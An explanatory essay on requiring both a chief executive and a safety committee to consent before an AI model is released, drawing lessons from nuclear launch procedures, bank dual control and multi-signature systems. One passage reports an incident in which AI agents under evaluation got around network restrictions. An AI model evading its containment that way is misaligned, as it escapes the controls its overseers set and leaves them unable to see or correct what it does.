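# Two-person rules for AI releases: requiring consent from both the chief executive and a safety committee

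## What requiring two consents for an AI release means

A two-person rule for AI releases allows a developer to release a model only if both its chief executive and an independent safety committee expressly consent. This requirement is called dual consent, and a person or body whose consent the company needs before it acts is called a key holder. The idea comes from older settings such as missile silos, where two officers must each turn a key, and banks, where two employees may each hold half of a vault's combination.

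Something like dual consent has had support among specialists for a few years. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, put fifty statements about good practice to experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 people replied. One statement, labelled with the banking term "dual control", was that at least two people should make critical decisions in developing and deploying models. It ranked 23rd by average agreement, and even the lowest-ranked statement drew more agreement than disagreement. The statement is much looser than dual consent, though, because its examples include changes to training datasets and two engineers with the same boss would satisfy it.

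### The release decision and who makes it

A release makes a model available outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment; a release moves the model into external deployment. It need not involve a new model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's procedure for its most dangerous capabilities, a new review may also be needed when OpenAI lets customers fine-tune an existing model or publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy.

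The framework deals with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* put a model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Someone had to decide whether to give outsiders access to the model, and on what terms.

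Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff test the model and write a report on its capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews that report and, if the model has crossed a danger threshold, also assesses a report on the safeguards. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The chief executive also appoints the group's members to one-year terms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, still referred readers to these arrangements, but in August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the details may have changed.

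Leaving the decision with the chief executive is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers and found that only three had oversight by a board-level risk committee, while in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on risk and any deployment that follows from it. But the officer is a member of staff, so the second consent comes from inside the organisation that the chief executive runs.

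### A board committee, and what would make it independent

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. A board committee is a small group of directors with a particular job. Schuett and colleagues describe a risk committee as a permanent committee that oversees how the company manages risk. Because the board has authority over the chief executive, a committee of directors can say no to the chief executive in a way that an employee rarely can.

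A safety committee made up of directors may be fairly independent of the chief executive and still share the company's interest in shipping. When OpenAI (2024) set up its first Safety and Security Committee, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. He left that September, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, and OpenAI began to describe the committee as independent. heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned that description because all the members still sat on OpenAI's board. Whether that matters depends on whether the committee is meant to be independent of the chief executive or of the company.

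*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) takes a more exact standard from NASA, where software that astronauts' lives depend on is checked by a separate team with its own managers and budget. For a safety committee, technical independence would mean access to the evidence, and to people able to interpret it, without going through the team that wants to launch. Managerial independence would mean that the chief executive cannot remove members or decide what reaches their agenda. Financial independence would mean that members do not gain financially when a model is released. The paper's quick test is to ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension.

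Anthropic's financial rules for the outside reviewers of its risk reports are stricter than most boards could meet. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, so a director who owned shares in the company would not qualify. The individual reviewers also may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there.

Even members with no such ties may have little power if someone else can abolish the committee. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a proposal for governing AI systems that companies use internally, recommends an independent oversight board but concedes that much would depend on who could disband or overrule it. Its example is OpenAI's earlier board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023. He was back in his post within a week.

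### Four rules compared

Companies can involve both the chief executive and a safety committee in release decisions under several different rules. The simplest way to tell these rules apart is by what happens when the chief executive wants a release and the committee objects or doesn't answer.

| Rule | The committee says no | The committee says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive alone | The release goes ahead; the committee has no formal part | The release goes ahead |
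| Chief executive with an advisory committee | The chief executive may release anyway | The chief executive may release |
| Blocking veto | No release | The release goes ahead |
| Dual consent | No release | No release |

A blocking veto and dual consent give the same result whenever the committee gives a clear answer. When it gives none, the chief executive can go ahead with the release under a veto rule but not under dual consent.

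A committee may fail to answer because the papers arrive late, a seat is vacant, the launch date comes before a test the members want, or the members are split. OpenAI's committee had four members when Fortune (2025) described it. Suppose a committee of that size acts by majority, so that any decision takes three votes, and two members oppose a release while the other two are undecided. Under a veto, the model is released because the opponents are one vote short of blocking it. Under dual consent, the same split prevents the release because approval needs three votes and has none.

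The choice between a veto and dual consent also changes who has to act. With a veto, the committee must notice a problem, meet, and agree to object before the launch, so a chief executive gains by telling the members little or telling them late. With dual consent, the release cannot go ahead until the committee approves it, so the chief executive has a reason to provide the evidence early and in a form the committee can use. Neither rule guarantees a serious review, since a tired committee can let a release through without examining it closely.

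Under dual consent, a slow committee can hold up a good model, and the delay can turn into a false refusal, meaning the refusal of a release that should have gone ahead. A company that adopts the rule must either accept some false refusals or give its committee enough staff and meeting time to answer promptly.

Existing policies seem to account for the possibility that silence could block a release. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". The safety committee of OpenAI's board has more power than that group. When it was formed in May 2024, its task was to make recommendations. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns. This moved the committee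 from the second row of the table to the third, but the announcement does not require the company to get the committee's approval before a launch.

In one narrow case, Anthropic requires explicit approval of the risk report from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with power to elect directors. This applies when a major part of the argument for going ahead is that rival models already pose similar risks. Normally, the board and the Trust learn of the decision afterwards.

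Rosenbacke and colleagues use the poll before a rocket launch to make a related point. The launch team asks every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket without anyone having to win an argument first. Asking every station matters as much as letting each one object, because everyone on the line can tell when a station has not said "go". If a committee has a veto but is not polled, its silence could mean that it was content with the launch or that it never heard about it.

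### What each key adds

The chief executive runs the teams that build and sell the model, and a proposed release normally reaches the safety committee because the chief executive already favours it. In that case, any restraint has to come from the committee. Someone judging a dual consent rule will therefore learn more from the committee's membership and its access to evidence than from the chief executive's signature.

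A company could even choose not to require the chief executive's consent. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the South Korean company Naver leaves final decisions to its board or the board's risk management committee. The oversight board in *AI Behind Closed Doors* would also make the final decision on internal use alone. These examples raise the question of what the chief executive's consent adds.

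Requiring the chief executive's consent makes one identifiable person responsible for the release. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that every consequential decision should have such an owner, whom others can later ask to explain it, because responsibility tends to disappear inside committees. If a committee alone approves a release that goes wrong, each member can blame the vote. A chief executive who has signed remains fully responsible even though the committee also consented. The benefit shrinks if the chief executive may delegate the approval to a subordinate, as OpenAI's framework permits.

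Requiring the chief executive's consent also protects the chief executive from pressure by the board and investors, who can be keener to release, for instance when a rival has just launched or money is running short. OpenAI's framework lets the board, where necessary, reverse a decision or mandate a different course. On its face, this would let the board turn a "no-go" into a "go" as well as reverse approvals. Under dual consent, the board could not overturn a refusal by instruction. It could still replace the chief executive with someone willing to sign, but a dismissal is slower than an instruction and far harder to hide.

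These are real gains, though they matter in fewer cases. A chief executive who opposes a launch will usually just not propose it.

### Checking that an order is genuine and judging whether it is wise

Under many two-person rules, the second person is there only to stop an impostor, a thief or a colleague acting alone. A missile crew, for example, compares the code in a launch order with a code from a sealed envelope. If the codes match, the order is authentic, and the crew is not supposed to judge whether it is wise.

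A safety committee could treat its own key the same way, checking whether the chief executive really approved this version of the model and whether staff ran the required tests. A good company secretary could do most of that in an afternoon, and the answer would nearly always be yes. The check would catch an employee who tried to release a model without authority. It would not stop a chief executive who follows every step and makes a bad decision, which is the case dual consent exists to address.

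Judging the merits of a release is a different job, because the members have to decide whether the safeguards are good enough and whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Well-informed people will disagree about both. Anthropic's policy provides for both kinds of review. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company kept to its main procedural commitments, a review that by its terms concerns "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Separately, outside reviewers of a risk report comment on the strength of its reasoning and explain where they disagree. A committee that must consent to a release needs to do something much closer to the second kind of review, with the power to refuse.

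Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this takes information, independence and time as well as authority, and time may be the scarcest. They cite an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents under evaluation got around network restrictions. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. One incident cannot establish how long checking usually takes, but these engineers worked inside the company with full access and still needed about two months. Part-time directors who receive a thick report three days before a launch are therefore in a poor position to judge it. They will probably just check that the paperwork is in order, whatever their terms of reference.

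### Capture, collusion and deadlock

Dual consent can fail even when the company follows the rule exactly, because one key holder may be captured. A key holder is captured when they lose their independent judgment because another party controls their information, post, pay or staff. If committee members owe their seats to the chief executive and see only what the chief executive's staff choose to show them, they may sincerely approve every release, but their approval reflects only the chief executive's judgment.

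Collusion is an open or tacit agreement between the key holders to consent for their own benefit, against the purpose of the rule. If the chief executive and the committee members all hold shares that will rise on a launch, they can collude without discussing it, because each side can see what the other would prefer. Collusion and capture both tend to produce false approval, meaning consent to a release that the key holders should have refused.

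A deadlock occurs when one key holder consents, the other does not, and neither gives way. Because a release needs both consents, a deadlock blocks it just as a refusal would, and the party that wanted the launch will look for a way around it. Protecting a company against one failure can expose it to another. For example, committee members who cannot be removed are hard to capture, but there is also no easy way to change their decision if they are wrong about a model.

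## What nuclear weapons practice shows about two-person control

Under the US military's two-person concept, no one may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts, or act alone on them. The best-known example is the two-key launch of a Minuteman III nuclear missile. This procedure is a strong defence against a rogue officer, but not against a bad order from the president. A company that copied only the two-key procedure would likewise have no defence against a bad order from its chief executive.

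### How a Minuteman launch works

Only the president can order a launch. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) describes how the president chooses a war plan and then proves their identity to the Pentagon's war room with a special code. The war room then sends a launch order straight to the crews. The order is shorter than a tweet and contains the plan, the starting time, a code to unlock the missiles and a code to authenticate the order.

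A missile crew is two officers who spend a 24-hour shift in a control centre about 60 feet underground. The centre has a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. The safe contains sealed authenticators, which hold the codes that a genuine order should match. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires both officers to authenticate an order before they send any command to enable or launch a missile. One officer may sleep during a quiet shift, but both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorised act while the authenticators' container is unlocked or while most kinds of visitor are in the room.

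If the codes match, the crew enables the missile. An officer quoted in Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* compares this step to cocking a pistol. The two officers then turn their launch controls together. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes an older control centre in which the key switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both. Wiese describes a key and three other switches that the crew must turn at the same moment. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that each officer needed both hands when the Air Force demonstrated the procedure to journalists in February 2025.

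Turning the keys sends one launch vote. A launch normally takes votes from two separate crews, so four people have to act. An airborne command post can also supply the second vote.

A single vote may still have some power. The Air Force requires a "one-vote timer" of at least 30 minutes, so that other control centres have time to notice a lone launch command and inhibit it. The safety rules do not specify what happens when the timer runs out, but the delay would make little sense unless an unopposed vote could eventually take effect. If it can, the other centres have only a limited time to veto the launch, and it goes ahead if they do nothing. This is understandable for a force that may have to retaliate after an attack has destroyed most of its control centres, but an AI company has no comparable reason to treat silence as consent.

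In peacetime, the Air Force requires at least two control centres to be able to monitor each missile and inhibit its launch. If only one still can, its crew must clear the launch codes from its equipment and use a panel that can inhibit a launch but not start one, or else the missile must be locked in a safe position on site. The rules loosen at higher states of readiness. Even then, if the Air Force brings launch-capable panels into a lone centre, it must put two full crews there, and both crews must authenticate the order.

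A single crew also cannot block an authorised launch for good. Wiese explains that several control centres together can override one that tries. An officer who refuses to turn a key will therefore probably not prevent a war, because other crews can supply the votes. Dual consent for AI releases differs because no one else can consent in place of the chief executive or the safety committee.

### What makes the second person an effective check

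A second person is little use if they cannot tell what the first is doing. The U.S. Air Force's general instruction on nuclear safety (2020) requires each member of a two-person team to know the safety requirements of the task and to be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Anyone who sees such an act must step in immediately and report it. A person without these qualifications does not count towards the two, and can enter a restricted area only when escorted by a qualified two-person team.

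The military also screens everyone with physical access to nuclear weapons. Under its Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, it certifies them and continues to monitor them afterwards. According to Wiese, the programme tries to exclude both people who might launch without an order and people who might refuse an order to launch. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also excludes from these teams anyone with access to secrets about how to get round a weapon's protections and set it off.

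Finally, some weapons have locks that the crew cannot open on its own. U.S. Air Force doctrine describes a permissive action link as a device that prevents anyone from arming or firing a weapon until they enter an authorised code. Blair dates electro-mechanical locks on bombers to 1970, on silo-based missiles to 1977 and on submarines to 1997, and notes that high-level command centres hold the unlock codes. Two keys alone cannot protect against two people who collude, but with these locks, even two whole crews that agreed to start a war would still need a code from a higher command.

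### An order can be genuine and still be wrong

In late 1973, when Richard Nixon was president and the Watergate scandal was under way, an Air Force major named Harold Hering, who was training as a Minuteman crewman, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from "a sane president". The Air Force took him out of training. When he got no answer that satisfied him, he asked for other duties, but the Air Force discharged him in 1975 for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. At his board of inquiry, the Air Force maintained that an officer carrying out a launch order did not need to know whether it was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". A general later said that Hering had always hedged about whether he would turn his key. Hering denied this and said he had only wanted to know what checks existed above him.

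There was no check of the kind he had in mind, and there still isn't. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction calls the president the "sole authority" for using nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explains that the president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear strike and that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Blair points out that the defense secretary only gives advice, and only if asked, though many people assume the secretary has to confirm the order.

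Officers are supposed to refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to a refusal. There may not be time even for discussion, because the Pentagon normally sends the order directly to the crews and to senior commanders at the same moment. Blair thinks any attempt by the commanders to cancel it would almost certainly come too late.

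This arrangement grew out of a different worry. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces it to August 1945, when President Truman took control of any further atomic bombing after playing little part in planning the first attacks. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, says past reforms tried to stop a rogue commander or a mistake in a silo from starting a war, while current proposals try to prevent an unwise first strike. A rule that works very well against rogue commanders and silo mistakes can still fail to prevent an unwise first strike.

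There is a reasonable case for not letting the crews judge the order, because two officers underground know almost nothing about the crisis. If every crew weighed the merits, the decision would pass from an elected president to whoever was on shift. A second judgement has to come from someone near the president, with access to the same information. Other countries seem to do this. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, many nuclear states give a civilian defence chief or the head of the general staff an important role, although the details are often unclear.

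### Betts and Waxman's proposal to add certifiers

Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, proposed requiring two officials to certify any presidential order to use nuclear weapons first. The secretary of defense, or a designee, would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general, or a designee, would certify that it was legal. The proposal addresses the danger that the military might carry out an order the president gave without proper thought, and the opposite danger that officers might disobey an order because they doubted it or found it immoral. Betts and Waxman did not want to rely on disobedience, so their procedure would be written into law, giving officers firm legal grounds for resisting an order that lacked the certifications. Requiring certification would also make it harder for a hacker or an unstable aide to insert a false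 order.

Neither certificate covers whether the strike is wise. An official who thought the order insane would presumably find a reason not to sign, but the proposal still gives officials less power than dual consent gives a safety committee. Blair considered the proposal one of the strongest of its kind, but warned that the legal certificate would be a rubber stamp unless officials worked through the legal questions in advance and drew up firm guidelines.

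The most common objection to any such plan is that it would take too long. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Betts and Waxman would exempt any response to an enemy attack, which mostly answers the objection because a government considering a first strike will often have hours or days. The exemption works less well when the president believes an attack is about to begin or when the warning is ambiguous. If the president alone decides whether it applies, he or she can use it to bypass the certifiers. There is also a practical problem. Blair reports that in exercises and real alerts, emergency calls often failed to reach key advisers in time.

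*The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to the proposal, raised a broader worry about changing a system that had worked. It credited the existing system with helping to deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. That record is good evidence about deterrence but much weaker evidence about what would happen after an unwise order, since no president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945.

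Constitutional authority is a harder problem. The president is commander in chief, so opponents can argue that Congress has no right to make a military command depend on a subordinate's signature. Betts and Waxman would prefer the executive branch to adopt the procedure itself. Failing that, they defend a law as a way to ensure that the military properly carries out the president's commands. This argument suits the defense secretary's certificate much better than the attorney general's, which could stop a command that everyone knows to be genuine. Blair thought it debatable whether Congress could dictate the chain of command, and suggested that it withhold money for new nuclear weapons until the executive produced something better. A president who adopts a procedure voluntarily can also withdraw it.

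The president can also dismiss both certifiers, and this can work quickly. In October 1973, Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general both left office rather than dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor, and the next official in line dismissed him the same evening. *Should the President Have Sole Authority to Launch a Nuclear Attack?* (Negin, 2018) reports a proposal by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter to require the agreement of the vice president and the speaker of the House of Representatives, neither of whom the president can fire. Both are next in the line of succession, so the government already tracks where they are, and Gronlund, Wright and Fetter think the two could take part even in a decision to retaliate.

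Their plan answers the dismissal objection but makes the constitutional one more serious, because a leader of Congress would hold part of a military command. The more independent a certifier is, the harder it is to fit them into a chain of command that ends with the president. Companies have more freedom because no constitution gives a chief executive sole authority over releases. A board can limit the chief executive's authority, but a chief executive who could remove committee members could get around a refusal the way Nixon did.

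### Thor: two governments with a key each

Between 1959 and 1963, Britain had 60 American-made Thor missiles under a different kind of two-key rule. The two governments had agreed in 1958 that any launch would need a joint decision. Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles, and the warheads stayed in American custody. A British officer held the key needed to launch the missile, and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead. Canada accepted American warheads for its Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles under dual-key control in 1963.

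The two officers in a Minuteman control centre have the same employer and commander, so both are under the same pressure to obey a bad order from the top. The two Thor key holders answered to different governments. The British government could not order the American officer to turn his key or replace him with someone more willing, and the United States had no such power over the British officer. Each government also had its own reasons to refuse. A launch from eastern England would have invited a Soviet attack on Britain, and the United States did not want an ally to be able to start a nuclear war with American warheads.

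The drawback was that either government could make the missiles useless by refusing consent or being unreachable. This was a serious problem for weapons that stood above ground and took about fifteen minutes to prepare. Neither government ever ordered a launch, so nobody knows how the arrangement would have worked in a dispute. Disputes did test the later dual key between the United Nations and NATO over air strikes in Bosnia.

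Dual consent for AI releases needs to resemble the control of Thor missiles more than that of Minuteman missiles. A committee that reports to the chief executive is like the second officer in a Minuteman silo, who answers to the same command as the first. The British and American vetoes over Thor were so independent because each side stood to lose something different if the other got its way, and even a committee of directors lacks that separate stake.

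### How an extra check can make things worse

Adding a second check does not always make a system safer. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to pay for more guards at nuclear facilities. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) argued that more guards could reduce security through common failures, shirking and overcompensation.

A common failure is a backup that has the same weakness as the thing it backs up, or that adds a weakness that can defeat the whole system. Every extra guard, for example, is one more person who might help a thief. If one guard in a thousand would do so, a force of ten has about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a force of fifty about 5%. A second key holder does not add this danger, because neither key holder can release a model alone. But if the chief executive and the committee rely on the same test report, an error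 in it will mislead both.

Shirking means people take less care because they expect someone else to catch the problem. The committee may assume that the company's engineers have already found anything serious, while the chief executive may sign quickly because the committee will also be looking at it. The Air Force's rule that both officers must authenticate the order themselves partly addresses this. A company could similarly have each key holder write down their reasons before seeing the other's.

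Overcompensation occurs when a safeguard makes people overconfident, as when a driver with better brakes goes faster. Under a two-person rule, a chief executive who would otherwise have dropped a doubtful launch might send it to the committee to see whether it passes. If the committee is weaker than the chief executive believes, the company may release models that one careful person deciding alone would have held back.

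The evidence for this is fairly thin. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it occurs in real organisations. Sagan also accepts that extra guards may be worth having. His argument supports keeping the second check separate from the first much more than it supports having no second check.

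### What a company can copy

The most useful practice to borrow is probably how the Air Force handles a missing control centre. If a safety committee loses its quorum, new releases should stop until it is restored, while whoever remains keeps the power to pause or withdraw a model. A rule can require two people to start something dangerous and still let either of them stop it. The two-crew rule for a lone centre also suggests that, in an emergency, a qualified substitute should stand in for the missing key holder, rather than the remaining one acting for both.

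The standard of competence also applies to a safety committee. At least some members should be able to recognise a badly run safety test without the launch team's help. A director who cannot follow the evidence may still be useful on the committee but, like the escorted visitor, should not count towards the number needed for a vote. Missile crews also train every month, partly on simulated emergencies. A committee could practise by reviewing papers from an old release, with a serious flaw planted in them to test whether its members notice.

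A company could build a rough equivalent of a permissive action link. Its systems could block the publication of a model's weights, or customer access to the model, until the committee's own staff entered a credential, so an instruction from the chief executive would not be enough by itself. The lock would be weaker than the military one because the company's engineers run the systems and may be able to bypass it, but they would have to do so deliberately and would probably leave a record.

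Other features of nuclear practice fit AI releases badly. Judging whether a release is safe involves nothing like matching codes. A company may lose money and customers by delaying a release, but its directors will rarely have to decide within ten minutes, so the best argument for letting the president decide alone applies only weakly to a chief executive.

Personnel screening would need the largest change. The military looks for people who will reliably carry out a valid order, and it discharged Hering, an officer who wanted to know more before promising to do so. A safety committee should be at least as trustworthy and well trained as a missile crew, but it needs members who will ask the kind of question Hering asked and refuse consent if the answer is poor.

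## How banks and multi-signature systems split authority

Unlike missile crews, who almost never receive a real launch order, bank employees handle money all day. A few will be tempted to steal it, and many more will eventually mistype something when tired. Banks have therefore had a lot of practice at splitting authority so that no employee can move a large sum alone, whether by theft or by mistake. Operators of cryptocurrency systems later built the same idea into software. Their rules are simple enough that anyone can calculate how often they should fail, but two large thefts have shown that the calculation leaves out some causes of failure.

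### How banks divide a task

Under dual control, two people take part in the same act and are each accountable for it. Joint custody applies this to physical assets, as when two employees each hold part of a vault's combination. Segregation of duties divides the steps of a single transaction among different people. One employee might enter a payment, another approve it, and a third compare the bank's records with the money that moved. An employee who enters a false payment then has no control over the records that would expose it.

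The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, treats separation of duties as one control among several. *Internal Control*, part of its handbook for bank examiners, also lists limits on each person's authority, restricted access to assets and records, rotation of duties, and unscheduled reviews. It warns that even well-trained staff with good intentions can become "distracted, careless, tired, or confused".

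In a booklet for bank directors that has since been replaced, the OCC (2000) reported losses at banks that had never separated duties or had not followed their own rules for separating them. These cases are a good reason to separate duties, but they don't show how often separation prevents a loss, because they include only banks that lost money.

A bank can also have dual control in name only. An examination report from the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits, describes a vault drawer with two locks that held bearer bonds, which belong to whoever holds them. Tellers could easily get both keys, so the examiners concluded that the bank did not have dual control over the bonds. The bank's outside accountant had already noticed the problem. The report may be a teaching example, but the same mistake is easy to make. A two-person rule for AI releases would have the same flaw if the chief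 executive's staff could open the system that stored the safety committee's credential.

Segregation is probably more useful to an AI developer than joint custody. The executive who wants a launch often also runs the teams that test the model, write the report, and operate the publishing system. If all of them answer to the chief executive, the committee's consent is the only step that someone else controls. A company could move at least the testing or the publishing system to staff who report elsewhere.

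### Compulsory leave

Many frauds need daily upkeep, such as moving money or altering entries to keep a loss hidden. The Federal Reserve therefore tells banks to keep employees in sensitive posts away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. It issued this guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions*, in 1996 after large trading losses caused by illegal activity. It kept the two-week absence when it revised the guidance in October 2025 to remove references to reputational risk.

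Most of the guidance is about keeping absent employees from doing or directing their work. Another employee must process the absent person's daily work, the step most likely to reveal anything odd. The bank must cut off remote access and stop colleagues from carrying out the absent person's instructions. The absence should last long enough for all pending transactions to clear. Small banks may rotate assignments continuously instead, and managers may grant exceptions if they document them and tell the internal auditors.

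Mandatory leave works less well against a bad release decision, which usually happens once and needs no further action to sustain it. It would help more with checking the evidence given to the committee. If the same safety lead always writes the committee's report, they may have got into the habit of leaving out awkward results or describing weak tests generously. For one release a year, a company could have someone else prepare the report from the raw data, without the usual author's help. The committee would then learn whether the two reports agree.

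### Two people to direct a bank

The European Union applies a similar idea to the people who run a bank. Under *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), supervisors may authorise a bank only if "at least two persons effectively direct the business". This is looser than dual consent because it does not require both people to approve each important decision. It mainly prevents a bank from depending entirely on one person's presence and judgement.

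French regional banks wanted the chair of the board to count as one of the two people the rule requires, but the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises large banks in the euro area, objected. The EU's General Court (2018) ruled on four of these cases together and agreed with the ECB, as Orrick's *EU General Court Considers Meaning of Effective Director Under CRD IV Directive* explains. A chair whose job is to supervise management may do so less effectively if he or she also helps to run the business, even without the title of chief executive.

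For an AI developer, this is a reason to keep the chief executive off the safety committee. It is also a reason to keep committee members out of the launch team's planning meetings, even though attending for months would spare them surprises at the end. Members who attend may help choose the safeguards and the launch date, and would then be reviewing their own work. Committee members can ask for evidence early without helping to plan the launch.

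Draft guidelines from the European Banking Authority would also have banks document the duties of each board member, senior manager and holder of a key function, and map how those duties fit together (A&O Shearman, *EBA consults on revised guidelines on internal governance under CRD VI*, 2025). The ECB (2026) plans to publish a report on good governance practice in early 2027, after the Authority has finished its guidelines. An AI developer could make such a map for a release in an afternoon and see whether one person's name appeared at every step.

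### A payment that three people approved

In August 2020, Citibank mistakenly sent nearly $900 million to lenders, even though three people had reviewed the payment. The bank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On August 11, five lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one, and Revlon had sent Citibank enough money to pay every lender the interest that had built up so far. The principal, the sum Revlon had borrowed, was not due for another three years.

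*In Re: Citibank* (2022), a judgment of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, describes how the bank processed the payment. The easiest, and perhaps the only, way to handle the exchange in Citibank's loan software was to enter it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff would then direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank. The software sent payments out by default, so to keep the principal in the bank an employee had to tick three boxes, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, and enter the wash account's number for each.

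Citibank used a "six-eye" procedure for such transactions, in which a maker entered the payment, a checker verified it and an approver made a final check.

- The maker spent about half an hour building the transaction. He ticked only the PRINCIPAL box, believing that this was enough, and emailed the checker that the principal was going to the wash account.
- The checker reviewed the entry and saw the wash account in the PRINCIPAL field. He shared the maker's belief and missed the two empty fields. He then asked the approver for final approval, with a note that the principal was "set to Wash".
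- The approver, a senior manager in Delaware, had the checker's note and the same mistaken belief about the software.

The bank's manual gave the correct instruction, so any of the three could have caught the error by comparing the screen with the manual, but each compared it with what he thought he knew. The third reviewer added very little because all three were checking for the same wrong thing. Someone who ignored the boxes and compared the amount about to leave the bank with the amount Revlon had sent would probably have noticed a gap of almost $900 million.

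Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. According to Choate (2022), some lenders returned about $385 million, while others kept more than $500 million. Revlon was in financial trouble, and investors were trading shares of the loan at 20% to 30% of face value, so the mistake had saved the lenders who kept the money from a likely loss. A trial court ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it. In September 2022, the Second Circuit vacated that ruling because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment.

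One failed payment is not enough to establish how often three-person approval fails, because a large bank makes an enormous number of payments correctly. It does show that several people can approve a decision without any of them adding new information. The consequences could be worse for an AI developer. Citibank had a chance of recovering its money in court, but a company that publishes a model's weights by mistake has no practical way to recover every copy.

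The software's default matters too. It sent the money unless someone stopped it correctly in three places, much as a blocking veto lets an action go ahead unless someone objects.

### The arithmetic of m-of-n

Banks enforce their rules mostly through procedure, but a multi-signature system enforces its rule in software. Each of n key holders has a secret digital key, and the system carries out an action only after at least m of them have signed. A system with three key holders that needs two signatures is called 2-of-3.

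Such a system can go wrong in two ways. Too few key holders may be available to sign something they would all approve, or someone may gain control of enough keys to sign whatever they like. The same formula covers both. If each key is in a given state with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least m of the n keys are in that state is:

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up for every k from m to n

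Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k keys from n. To find the chance that enough keys are available, let p be the chance that any one key is available. To find the chance that enough are compromised, let p be the chance that any one key is compromised. For three common rules, the formula reduces to:

- 2-of-2: p²
- 2-of-3: 3p² − 2p³
- 3-of-5: 10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵

Suppose, for illustration, that each key is available 95% of the time when someone needs it and has a 5% chance of being compromised.

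| Rule | Enough keys available | Too few keys available | Enough keys compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 90.25% | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| 2-of-3 | 99.28% | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 99.88% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Moving from one key to 2-of-2 makes compromise twenty times less likely but nearly doubles the chance of being stuck. Of the three multi-key rules, 2-of-2 is by far the easiest to block. One missing key blocks it, while it takes two to block 2-of-3 and three to block 3-of-5, regardless of the 95% figure. If each key is available with probability p, 2-of-3 is more available than 2-of-2 by 2p²(1 − p), which is positive for any p between 0 and 1. The 3-of-5 rule is also more available than 2-of-2 as long as each key is available more than about 12% of the time.

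A 3-of-5 scheme does better than 2-of-2 in both respects. An attacker has five keys to target instead of two but needs three of them, so an attack is less likely to succeed as long as each key has less than about a 12% chance of being compromised.

Dual consent is a 2-of-2 rule that requires one signature from the chief executive and one from the safety committee. Under a 2-of-3 or 3-of-5 rule, any key can substitute for another. If a company added a third key holder, such as its general counsel, and accepted any two signatures, the chief executive and the general counsel could release a model that the committee had refused. The table therefore supports having backups within each role more than it supports letting one role outvote another.

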